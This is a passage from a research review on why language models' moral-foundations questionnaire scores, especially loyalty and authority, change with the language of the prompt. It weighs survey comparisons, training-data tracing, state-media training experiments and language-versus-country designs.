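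Two of the 16 correlations reach the threshold, and both are negative. Mistral NeMo's centred loyalty score is highest in Japanese and lowest in Spanish, almost exactly the reverse of the order among people. One or two extreme values can turn up by chance among 16 correlations, so these two are weak evidence of a real reversal. The data don't support the first prediction, but they are too limited to rule out a moderate match.

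The models' scores match one another better than they match people's. Across all eight languages, correlations between pairs of models on raw loyalty range from 0.32 to 0.74 and average 0.55. A test of overall agreement gives a p-value of about 0.01. This gives the second prediction some support, but the order of languages that the models share differs from the human one. The models tend to score high in French, English and Russian, and low in Spanish, Arabic and Chinese.

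Shared values are only one possible reason for this agreement. All four models read the same translations, so a harshly worded Arabic item would lower all their Arabic scores. The models may also have similar gaps in their training data.

### What remains after centring

Removing the general level of the answers eliminates most of the agreement between models. The average correlation on centred loyalty is 0.27, and the overall test is no longer significant (p = 0.08). The correlation between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, however, rises from 0.46 to 0.81, which suggests that their agreement reflects something the two OpenAI models share more than the values of the languages' speakers.

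Centring changes the human scores too. Japanese respondents have the lowest average of the 19 nations on every foundation except purity. On care, they score 3.03, while the next-lowest nation, Peru, scores 3.62. A habit of choosing lower or middling answers could explain this pattern at least as plausibly as weaker moral views on nearly everything. Relative to their other foundations, Japanese speakers are only 0.29 points below Arabic speakers on loyalty, less than a fifth of the raw gap.

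As a result, a model has little variation to reproduce. People's centred loyalty ranges from −0.07 in Japan to 0.31 in Peru, a difference of 0.38 across all 19 nations. All four models vary more than this between languages, with centred ranges of 0.42 to 0.78. A model could be exaggerating real cultural differences, as a stereotype does, but its scores should then still put the languages in the same order as people's scores do.

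The best evidence for a cultural match is that GPT-4o-mini's centred loyalty score is lowest in Japanese, and Japanese speakers have the lowest score of the six groups. The gap between Japanese and Arabic is also 0.29 points for both the model and people. However, the Japanese respondents and the model read the same translation, which weakens this evidence because an off-putting Japanese word for "loyalty" would lower both scores. The match also doesn't extend to authority, where Japanese speakers have the lowest centred score of the six groups but GPT-4o-mini's score in Japanese is its second highest.

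### Which people count as speakers of a language?

All these correlations rely on a single human score for each language, which is plainly wrong for English. Ireland and New Zealand average 3.26 on loyalty, while Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa average 3.97. The five English-speaking samples span 0.89 points, more than the gap between any two language averages, excluding Japanese. The 19 nations also don't include the United States or Britain, which presumably account for much of the English text that models learn from.

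Spanish has a similar problem, since the survey covers five Latin American countries but not Spain. Atari and colleagues also list the survey language in Morocco as Spanish, although most Moroccans speak Arabic or a Berber language, and 97% of the Moroccan sample is Muslim. This may be an error in their table. If Aksoy selected people by that column, about one in six of her Spanish speakers would be Moroccan.

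These choices change the result considerably. GPT-4o-mini's raw loyalty correlation with people is 0.43 when all five English-speaking countries count equally and Morocco is left out. With other defensible choices, it changes as follows:

| Who represents the language | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| English: Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa only | 0.60 |
| English: Ireland and New Zealand only | 0.14 |
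| Spanish: Morocco included, as listed | −0.03 |

The model's answers are the same in every row, so a researcher could argue that GPT-4o-mini reflects its users' cultures, or that it doesn't, by choosing which version of the human data to compare them with.

The Arabic comparison depends less on which country is chosen. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco all score above 4 on loyalty, so the models' low Arabic scores don't match any Arabic-speaking population in the survey. However, the survey omits most of the Arab world, including Iraq, Algeria and Lebanon.

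Speakers within a country also differ. The standard deviation of loyalty within a nation is mostly between 0.7 and 1 point. Loyalty also varies with religion. Across the whole sample, Muslims average 4.16, Christians 3.85 and people without a religion 3.19. Farid and colleagues treat their six languages as different linguistic contexts, and say they don't assume that speakers of a language share one moral orientation.

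Online panels add another bias. Much of the MFQ-1 data came from websites that people visit because they are curious about their own morals. Atari and colleagues' stratified panels are better, but they still aren't random samples of a country, because they reach only people who are online and willing to answer surveys, and in Nigeria or Kenya only those who can do so in English. The quotas didn't always work either, since only 38% of the Peruvian sample were women. Samples like these could easily be off by a tenth of a point or more, which is enough to reorder French, English and Spanish, but they are much less likely to be off by the 1.5 points that separate Arabic speakers from Japanese speakers.

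### Do native speakers' values predict a model's decisions?

Farid and colleagues avoided both translation and the model's own questionnaire answers. They used 194 untranslated dilemmas per language from UNIMORAL, a collection that also includes MFQ-2 scores from the people who judged the dilemmas. For each language, they ran a regression to test whether the human MFQ-2 profile attached to a dilemma predicted which action the models chose. They merged equality and proportionality into a single fairness score, leaving five foundations.

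Few of the associations were distinguishable from zero:

- In English, fairness had a negative association with the models' choices, and in Spanish a positive one.
- In Russian, authority had a negative association and purity a positive one.
- In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no foundation had a significant association.

The association for care was not significant in any language, and Farid and colleagues report no significant result for loyalty. Six languages and five foundations give 30 associations, and about 1.5 of them would pass a 95% test by chance alone, which is not many fewer than the four that did. Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions have a sparse and inconsistent relationship with the values of the corresponding communities.

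That is a fair description of the results, but this regression measures something different from a comparison of questionnaire scores. Farid and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each language, so the results depend on differences among the people *within* a language. Suppose Russian annotators averaged 3.9 on loyalty and a model's decisions in Russian reflected exactly that level. If the model made the same kind of decision whether a particular dilemma's annotators scored 3.4 or 4.4, the regression would show no association. The same could happen in every language, even if the model matched each community's average.

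The meaning of a coefficient also depends on the dilemmas. A positive coefficient for purity means that the models chose the action coded as 1 more often when the annotators scored high on purity. This indicates a shared value only if purity regularly supports that action. In a dilemma about whether to report a colleague, loyalty to the colleague supports one action and loyalty to the employer supports the other. Even a strong influence of loyalty could cancel out when averaged over many such cases.

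Farid and colleagues also measured how strongly the words in each translated dilemma signalled each foundation, then used a second regression to test whether this predicted that the models would judge an action permissible. Loyalty wording made that judgement more likely in Hindi and less likely in Arabic, English, Russian and Chinese. The Arabic result doesn't fit a simple cultural explanation, since Arabic speakers score so high on loyalty. But words associated with loyalty can describe betrayal as well as solidarity, so a model that judged betrayal impermissible could also produce a negative association.

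### Written text and survey answers

Someone who favours the cultural explanation can reply that surveys are the wrong benchmark. A language model learns from what people have written in Arabic and put online, not from a random sample of Egyptians filling in a questionnaire. That text includes news, religious commentary, forum arguments, fiction and translations from English. People who write a lot are not typical of those who speak the language, and some of the text was written by people who died long ago. People may also write about loyalty differently from how they answer an anonymous survey. A country where nearly everyone takes patriotism for granted might produce less text defending it than one where people argue about it.

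This reply is reasonable, so a mismatch with survey averages can't refute every version of the cultural explanation. It does refute the simpler and more common version, in which a prompt in Arabic elicits the values of Arabic speakers. The remaining claim, that the model reflects a language's texts, needs its own evidence. Without an independent measure of how strongly Arabic or Spanish texts endorse loyalty, any set of scores is consistent with it. One could attribute a low Spanish score from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Spanish texts that endorse loyalty only weakly, and a high score from the next model to different training texts.

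In a better test, researchers would have native speakers rate how strongly samples of web text in eight languages endorse loyalty to country or community, then use the ratings to rank the languages before giving any model the questionnaire. Counting words wouldn't be enough, because a report on a treason trial mentions loyalty without endorsing it. If several models' loyalty scores followed the predicted order, both before and after centring, that would support the written-text version. The disagreements between models would still be hard for that version to explain. Developers draw on much of the same public web, so Spanish text that is lukewarm about loyalty should affect most models similarly. Yet of the eight languages, Spanish gets the third-highest centred loyalty score from Llama 3.1 and the lowest from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

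## Can the shifts be traced to the training data?

Training data could plausibly cause part of the shifts, but the link to loyalty is untested. Researchers have shown that training a model on a government's news makes its answers more favourable to that government, mainly in the language of the news. They did not measure loyalty or authority scores. Farid and colleagues traced a model's moral answers to its training text, but they used dilemmas instead of a questionnaire.

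### What "training data" can mean

During pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a huge collection of text. Developers then tune it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Score differences between languages could come from either stage, and researchers often use "training data" to refer to three separate causes.

One possible explanation is that the shifts come from the values expressed in the training texts. If so, languages should rank in a similar order across models, and replacing some of the Russian text with an equal amount of less patriotic Russian text should lower the Russian loyalty score.

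Another possible explanation is the amount of training text in each language. A model trained on little Farsi may distinguish poorly between moral concerns in Farsi, or rely on what it learned in English. Its profile would then be flatter or copy the English one, with no particular effect on loyalty or authority. GPT-4o-mini's flat Arabic profile fits this explanation, but its Spanish scores don't. Both OpenAI models have their lowest loyalty score in Spanish, even though it is one of the most common languages on the web.

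Tuning could also carry values from English into other languages. If developers tune mostly on English examples and reward harmless answers, care scores should be high in every language, and loyalty and authority scores should be lower. Tuning should also make scores more similar across languages, with the largest remaining differences in the languages it affects least. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the questionnaire before and after tuning.

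### Tracing a model's answers to its training text

OLMo-2-32B is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and anyone can search the text it learned from. Farid and colleagues used it to look for the sources of its moral reasoning:

1. They had the model reason through moral dilemmas and give a decision. They traced 26,382 answers in English, 6,072 in Chinese to dilemmas of Chinese origin, and 970 to untranslated dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.
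2. A tool called OLMoTrace searched an index of the training text for stretches of each answer that appear there word for word.
3. They merged the matching stretches and recorded which document and which collection each one came from.
4. They rated each document's relevance by how many words it shared with the dilemma and the answer, giving rarer words more weight.

In English, about 3.1% of the generated text matched training text. On the untranslated dilemmas, the share ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. The share was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model abstracts from varied sources rather than reproducing memorized judgements.

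That conclusion is reasonable, but the low percentage supports it less than it seems to. They ran the tool with a cap of 0.05 on "span density", which is also their name for the share of matched text. If the cap limits that share, no answer could have gone above 5%. They also note that only about 1% of the matched text was in the decisions, but each decision was a single digit, so it contained almost no text to match.

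The sources of the matched documents differed by language. More than 90% of the documents matched to English answers came from DCLM, a large web crawl. The share was 72% to 78% for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese, and 18% for Russian. Russian answers also matched more text from the later training stages. Farid and colleagues suggest that other languages may be concentrated in those stages, or that tuning examples resemble the step-by-step explanations they had asked for.

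Among matched documents with a web address, the share in the same language as the answer was about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. The shares were higher still for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. The method almost guarantees this result, because an exact search for a string of Arabic words can only find documents that contain those words. The high shares are therefore weak evidence that a model answering in Arabic draws on Arabic texts. If the model had learned an attitude to loyalty from English texts and expressed it in Arabic, the search would miss the English sources.

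Many matches also have little to do with morality. Some repeat the wording of the dilemma, and others are formatting that the prompt required. A good part of the Chinese matches came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code that is unlikely to be a source of moral views. The page that matched Arabic answers most often, 43 times, was an English-language commentary on Lebanese politics.

Farid and colleagues say that a match doesn't prove that a document caused a judgement. Documents can also influence a model without producing a match, since it could absorb a patriotic attitude from thousands of articles without repeating a sentence from any of them. OLMo-2 is primarily an English model, so its sources in other languages may not be typical.

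The method would help little with the questionnaire itself. An answer to an MFQ-2 item is a digit or a stock phrase such as "describes me fairly well", and finding that phrase in the training text would not explain why the model chose it. Tracing a loyalty score would require estimating how much each training document changes the probability of an answer.

### Does it matter where the developer is?

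If the values in a model came mainly from its developer's country, Chinese and American models should differ. Haslett and colleagues tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with models from the following companies:

| Country | Models |
|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4; Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick |
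| China | Baichuan2-13B; DeepSeek-V2-Lite and V3; Baidu's Ernie 4.5; Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus; Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 and Kimi K2; Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B; 01.AI's Yi-34B |

All 20 models answered MFQ-2 more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. When the prompt gave no nationality and each group was compared with the models' answers in that group's language, average similarity was 0.175 higher for the Americans. This gap did not differ significantly by the developer's country. When Haslett and colleagues included the prompts that assign the model a nationality, they did find a difference, but only of about 0.008. Matching the questionnaire's language to the respondents' raised similarity by 0.017, and changing the questionnaire from English to Chinese narrowed the gap by twice that, about 0.034.

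To find out which foundations were responsible, they removed each foundation's six items in turn and recalculated the similarities. The gaps below are calculated from their regression coefficients.

| Items removed | How much closer the models are to Americans |
|---|---|
| None | 0.175 |
| Care | 0.119 |
| Loyalty | 0.190 |
| Authority | 0.203 |

Much of the models' greater similarity to Americans comes from care, which the models and the Americans rated highly and the Chinese respondents rated only about average. Without loyalty and authority, the models look even more American, so their answers on these two foundations are relatively closer to those of Chinese respondents. But removing the loyalty answers raised the similarity to both groups, by about 0.03 for Americans and 0.01 for Chinese respondents, so those answers don't fit either group well.

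Part of the gap may come from the respondents. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, which suggests that the Chinese respondents varied more and were harder for any profile to match. But Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models leaned substantially further toward Americans than the average Chinese answers did.

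Given these results, the developer's country is unlikely to be the main cause of the profile, even though Chinese rules require models to embed socialist values. Haslett and colleagues offer three other possible explanations: about half of the text on the web is in English, some Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, and tuning for harmlessness could explain the high care scores. They call these explanations speculative because the companies don't disclose their training data. The first concerns the amount of English text and the values in it, while the other two could affect the values in a model's Chinese answers regardless of the values in Chinese texts.

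The study also doesn't report how the loyalty or authority scores change between English and Chinese, and its overall similarity measure can't show this. The study is therefore much more informative about why models from different countries resemble each other than about why one model's loyalty score changes with the language.

### Changing the text and measuring the result

The best way to test whether training texts cause a shift is to change them. In an early comparison that held the language constant, Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike and on Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked democracy, freedom, collective action and figures from Chinese history to very different adjectives.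 Training on Chinese text can therefore produce quite different attitudes depending on who wrote and edited the text. However, word embeddings can't answer a questionnaire, and associations between words are very different from a loyalty score.

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) tested whether training in one language changes a model's values in others. They took mT5-small, a multilingual model with 0.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on text from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran in Farsi, Hindi, Korean or Russian. They also tried English news from outlets with different politics. They then gave the model 237 two-option statements in 13 languages, based on the World Values Survey, which covers political culture, security and religion, among other topics, but has no loyalty scale.

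Training on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or the news changed 7% to 35% of the model's answers, and training on the same number from the Bible or the Quran changed 9% to 43%. Religious text had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was smaller than one would expect between the Bible and an encyclopedia. Among the news sources, the politically neutral Reuters tended to change the most answers. In each test language, mostly the same answers changed regardless of the language of the training text. Only 14% of the changes appeared with just one training language.

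Given these results, a change in a model's loyalty score after training on Arabic news, for example, doesn't by itself show that the model picked up the values in the text. Almost any further training can flip a small model's answers, so the change has to be compared with the effect of training on other text in the same language and of the same length. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the text may not be the main reason for the shifts, though larger models may behave differently.

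Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, made such a comparison. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles scripted by the Chinese government
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates
- a random sample of Chinese web pages, without the articles in the other two sets

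They then tuned each version in the standard way, in English. They asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with the original model's. If the training had no effect, the new answer should be more favourable to the government about half the time.

After only 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80%. All three kinds of text raised it, but scripted articles did so the most. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

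The amount and language of the added text were the same in each condition, so the extra effect of scripted news must come from its content. The effect persisted after the English tuning, which shows that tuning doesn't necessarily erase what a model learned from texts in another language. It was strongest when the questions were in Chinese, but English answers changed too. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, probably because models break text into pieces, some of which these languages share with Chinese.

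This is good evidence that the content of training texts can make a model's answers differ between languages, but MFQ-2's loyalty items don't measure favourability to a government. A model could praise the Communist Party and still give a middling answer on whether children should learn to be loyal to their country. The authority item about a strong leader seems more likely to be affected, though Waight and colleagues didn't test it. Commercial developers also train their models on far more Chinese text than Llama 2 was trained on, so the same number of articles might have much less effect.

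### State media and loyalty scores

The training collections that developers use contain government-written text. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual collection, overlapped heavily with state-scripted or state-selected articles. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from these articles, which suggests that the articles were in their training data.

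Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted only pages from state media's own websites. In another large web collection, these made up 5.3% of pages in Arabic, 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The low Chinese figure is consistent with the 1.64%, because only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. Most state-written text in Chinese reaches the training data through copies on other sites, so counting official websites can badly understate it.

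Commercial models answer differently by language in the way the training experiment predicts. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about China in both Chinese and English, human raters who didn't know which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions on other subjects, the figure was about 50%. With a language model as the judge, the effect was larger in GPT-4o (84.0%) than in GPT-3.5 (72.6%). If the cause were too little Chinese text or a weak command of Chinese, the more capable model should have shown a smaller effect.

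Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Where the press is less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. Good Authority, a political science site, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, so the effect isn't limited to older models. Comparing countries can't establish the cause on its own, because those with a free press also differ in wealth, public opinion and how much they publish online. The 37-country comparison also covers only one of Aksoy's eight languages, Japanese. Chinese and Farsi weren't in the sample, and the others have too many speakers outside any one country.

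State media doesn't obviously explain the loyalty scores. Its websites make up about five times as large a share of Arabic pages as of Russian ones, and governments control the outlets behind 83% of those Arabic pages. If such text raised loyalty scores, models should score higher in Arabic, but all four models Aksoy tested score lower on loyalty in Arabic than in Russian. Copies of state media text on other sites could change the comparison, as could the wording of the Arabic items. Arabic state media also belongs to many governments, some of them rivals, so praise for one may have little effect on the score for an item that just says "country".

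### How much each kind of evidence supports a causal claim

Correlations between languages and scores are the weakest evidence that training data causes the shifts, because languages also differ in their share of the web and in how the questionnaire was translated. Tracing adds little for loyalty, because it can show that a phrase was in the training text but not that the phrase changed an answer. It also can't detect values that carried over from one language to another without shared wording. Only the interventions justify causal claims. They show that the content of Chinese news can change a model's answers about China's government, more in Chinese than in English. It is plausible, but still a guess, that training content also causes the loyalty and authority shifts.

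In the missing experiment, researchers would train three copies of an open, untuned model on equal amounts of Arabic text. The first copy would get texts that Arabic speakers rate as strongly supportive of loyalty to country or community, the second texts they rate as lukewarm about it, and the third texts on unrelated subjects. All three would answer MFQ-2 in Arabic and English before and after the same English tuning. If the values in the texts matter, centred loyalty should rise in the first copy and not in the others. A similar change in all three would suggest that the amount of Arabic text caused it. A difference between the copies that disappeared after tuning would show that tuning had overridden the texts' effect.

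## What happens when language and country are varied separately?

Translating the whole questionnaire changes several things at once, so the shift in the loyalty score can't be traced to any one of them. The items, instructions and answer labels all change, and the country that the model takes the loyalty items to mean may change too. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning may change with the language of the prompt.

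Some researchers have varied one or two of these factors while holding the rest fixed. None appears to have published loyalty scores for each combination, but their results help narrow down the causes.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, had models judge moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. They took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and adapted 1,048 from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged every dilemma in all four combinations of reading in English or Chinese and reasoning in English or Chinese. Four more models took part only in the conditions where the reading and reasoning languages matched.

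For each of the nine models, they measured how far the share of "wrong" verdicts moved when one language changed and the other stayed the same. The averages are in percentage points:

| | Language of the dilemma changes | Language of the reasoning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit dilemmas | 3.46 | 7.16 |
| Chinese dilemmas | 3.34 | 6.88 |

The exact effect sizes are uncertain. Recalculating them from each model's listed verdict shares gives 7.2 and 11.3 points for the Reddit dilemmas, and 2.0 and 6.2 for the Chinese ones. The language of the reasoning has the larger effect either way.

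On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the dilemma and changing the language of the reasoning each reversed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the dilemma's language reversed 16%, and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. But the reversals from changing the dilemma's language went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, whereas reasoning in Chinese tended to make the verdicts more lenient.

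To find out whether the models' moral priorities had changed too, Li, Kang and De Bie had five language models rate how far each foundation guided the person telling the story, from −2 to 2. They then fitted a regression for each model and condition:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d x_d$$

$P$ is the probability of a "wrong" verdict and $x_d$ is the story's rating on foundation $d$. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the model's general severity, and $\beta_d$ is how much foundation $d$ affects the verdict. If the model became more lenient about everything, only $\beta_0$ would change. If loyalty started to count for more or less, the loyalty coefficient would change.

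The order of the coefficients changed little across conditions (the average rank correlation was 0.88), but severity changed considerably. Li, Kang and De Bie conclude that the models' priorities stay the same while the harshness of their judgments varies. The distinction resembles the one between a change in loyalty and a change in how a model uses the rating scale.

The conclusion is less certain for loyalty itself. The next table shows the average size of the change in each coefficient. Authority has two rows because the team separated authority within families from authority in institutions.

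| | Reddit: dilemma language | Reddit: reasoning language | Chinese: dilemma language | Chinese: reasoning language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General severity | 0.177 | 0.360 | 0.232 | 0.392 |
| Loyalty | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Family authority | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| Institutional authority | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

When the Chinese dilemmas appeared in English, loyalty's coefficient changed more than any other foundation's. The overall order can stay stable despite a change like this. The change could also come from the ratings, because the five models rated the English and Chinese versions separately. On a sample of 40 difficult cases, the models' loyalty ratings agreed with those of two bilingual people only slightly better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance agreement).

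One dilemma shows how loyalty can stay important in both languages but lead to different verdicts. A woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. In English, a model judged that she was wrong to expose her brother, but in Chinese it judged that she had acted out of concern for the family. The researchers read the English answer as treating disclosure as a betrayal of the brother, and the Chinese answer as treating secrecy as a betrayal of the family. They picked this case because the answer changed so much between languages, so it isn't typical.

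Language may not be the only cause of the reasoning effect. The instruction for Chinese reasoning began "You are a native Chinese speaker", which also assigns an identity. In a small follow-up with 30 dilemmas, three models had to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the reversals by 12% to 33%, but for two of the models that was a difference of one verdict. The Chinese reasoning also had only about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese script is more compact, but shorter deliberation could also have made the verdicts more lenient.

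Li, Kang and De Bie coded the moral content of dilemmas and did not give the models a moral foundations questionnaire, so their percentages can't be converted into points on a loyalty scale. Their results do suggest a risk for questionnaire studies of reasoning models. If the language a model reasons in changes how high it rates items in general, all six foundation scores could shift together.

### Naming a country while the language stays the same

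The opposite approach is to keep the questionnaire the same and name a country in the prompt. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave MFQ-2 to small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, with each prompt assigning one of 19 national backgrounds. Each model answered 50 times per country, and he compared the answers with Atari and colleagues' 19-nation survey.

The clearest result is that Llama 3.1 8B gave much the same loyalty and authority scores whichever country the prompt named, although people's scores vary widely between nations. Mistral 7B varied more, but its answers were far from people's for every country. On average across the models, the answers matched people's least well for Japan. One would expect this from a model that hardly adjusts its answers, because Japanese respondents scored so low.

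Münker also tested each item for differences between the national backgrounds. The results vary so much by model that a general verdict is hard to justify:

| | Items that differed significantly by country, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 |

He concludes that models often fail to distinguish between cultures. By this test, that is true of Mistral 7B but not of Qwen 2.5 7B, though a statistically significant difference can still be tiny or in the wrong direction. Two of the six items he found most responsive across models belong to the loyalty scale. One is about teaching children to be loyal to their country, and the other is the sports-team item, which hardly measures loyalty in people.

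The distances he reports between the models and the human data are only useful for ranking the models, because they can't all be mean absolute differences, as he calls them. Two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 points, and one of his values is 4.335. On this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B came closest to people (0.817), ahead of the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B (1.143).

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared models with far more people: 90,802 in 48 countries. The models were asked to estimate how the average person in each country would answer each question, rather than to play a national character. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the team asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers from versions of GPT-3.5,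 GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in some non-Western countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Authority was among the values they overestimated in Western countries. Neither the abstract nor Dolan singles out loyalty, so the models' errors on it may have been less consistent. When the team repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 new participants in nine countries, the models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western countries.

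Zewail and colleagues call this stereotyping, because people also tend to credit groups similar to their own with more good qualities. For authority, flattening the differences between countries would produce errors in the same directions. In the 19-nation survey, New Zealanders average 3.48 on authority and Egyptians 4.18. A model that answered 3.83 for every country would be 0.35 too high for New Zealand and 0.35 too low for Egypt without stereotyping either. Answering habits also complicate the comparison, since a model could correctly identify which values Nigerians rank highest and still underestimate how often they choose the top of the scale.

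Flattening also occurs with everyday norms and with prompts in languages other than English. Eriksson and colleagues repeated their estimates of everyday norms for 16 societies in the local languages, and every model's estimates still varied less between societies than the survey results did.

### Portraying a country and answering in its language

When a prompt requests the average Egyptian's answers, the model has to use information about Egyptians, which it doesn't need when the prompt only presents the items in Arabic. A model could therefore estimate correctly that Egyptians score high on loyalty and still give middling loyalty answers in Arabic. How well it portrays a culture wouldn't show whether the language alone brings out that culture's values, or explain why scores change when no country is named.

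*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) tested both situations in one model, TypeSafe AI's JEV, which writes no text and returns a probability for each answer option. The researchers gave it a 24-item survey of cultural values in English and Arabic, either with no respondent described or with matched descriptions of Saudis and Americans. The survey has no loyalty scale, but it covers national pride.

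Naming a nationality strongly affected JEV's answers. On a five-point scale, the Saudi respondents it portrayed were 0.77 points prouder of their country than the American ones in English, and 0.84 points prouder in Arabic. When no respondent was described, switching from English to Arabic did not move JEV's answers closer to its portrayal of Saudis. On a line where 0 is its average American profile and 1 its average Saudi profile, those answers were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

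The one exception was a prompt that asked in Arabic which answer a respondent would choose, without describing the respondent. The position then rose to 0.53. Perhaps the model guesses who takes surveys in Arabic when the question is about "the respondent", but not when the question is addressed to the model. MFQ-2 asks how well a statement describes "you or your opinions", so the exception may not apply to it, but it shows that small changes to the instructions can determine whether a model infers a country.

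Asseri and Asseri also combined descriptions in one language with items in the other. The gap between Saudi and American profiles was smaller in Arabic, and this was mainly connected with the language of the items. JEV doesn't write out any reasoning, so the items are most of what it has to respond to. This would explain the apparent conflict with the dilemmas, where reasoning language had the larger effect. JEV's gap on indulgence, a measure of how freely people enjoy life, was nearly three times as large as in the published country scores used as a benchmark, so the model doesn't simply reduce national differences.

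Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also varied language and compared one multilingual model's moral evaluations with survey data from many countries. The model's answers varied by language, but the variation didn't reproduce the differences between countries.

Haslett and colleagues came closest to a crossed experiment with MFQ-2, varying both the language of the prompt and the nationality it gave the model. Naming the respondents' own country raised the model's similarity to them by 0.014, about as much as using their language did. Doing both gave no significant extra benefit. However, their regression compares a matching country with a mismatched one, which doesn't show whether models infer a country from the language. Testing that requires comparing the effect of language with and without a named country. If language works mainly by suggesting a country, its effect should be smaller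 when the prompt names one. They also translated the whole prompt, so the effects of translating the items, instructions and labels can't be separated.

### A crossed experiment on loyalty

An inexpensive experiment could separate these causes for loyalty scores. English and Russian would be a good pair, since earlier studies disagree about whether Russian raises or lowers those scores. Some countries wouldn't suit this design. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies language and country label for ten countries, but it can't separate their effects for Nigeria, where the local study language is English.

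1. **Write several versions of the questionnaire.** Take the 36 items of MFQ-2 and add six reversed loyalty items. Prepare eight paraphrased versions in each language, using independent translators for the Russian ones. Some versions should avoid the word "loyal" altogether.
2. **Vary the language of the items and of the instructions separately.** This gives four combinations. The answer labels go with the instructions, and a smaller side test uses bare numbers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.
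3. **Vary the country.** One third of the prompts name no country. The others add that "country" in the statements means the United States or Russia. The United States matches the English items and is a mismatch for the Russian ones. The prompt shouldn't say "You are Russian", because that would ask for a portrayal.
4. **Control the reasoning.** The main experiment asks for an answer with no reasoning. A follow-up with reasoning models can fix the reasoning language without assigning a nationality.

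With four language combinations, three country conditions, eight versions and 20 runs of each, every model completes 1,920 questionnaires. Aksoy ran 800 per model.

The three items about one's country should be scored separately. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) found that people's answers to the loyalty items of MFQ-1 split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. If the model infers a country from the questionnaire's language, that should mainly affect its answers to the country items and not its answer to the item about a sports team.

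The table gives invented averages for those three items. Each cause acts alone and lowers the score by one point in Russian. The country named in the prompt makes no difference to a wording effect or a change in scale use. The scale-use column assumes that the Russian instructions and labels cause the lower answers.

| Items | Instructions | Inferred country: none named | Inferred country: US named | Inferred country: Russia named | Wording effect | Scale use |
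|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| English | Russian | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Russian | English | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Russian | Russian | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An ordinary study would have only the first and last rows, and without a named country every explanation gives the same drop from 4 to 3. The middle rows distinguish scale use from the other two explanations. Naming a country distinguishes an inferred country from a wording effect, because if the model is inferring a country, the gap between English and Russian items disappears once both refer to the same one.

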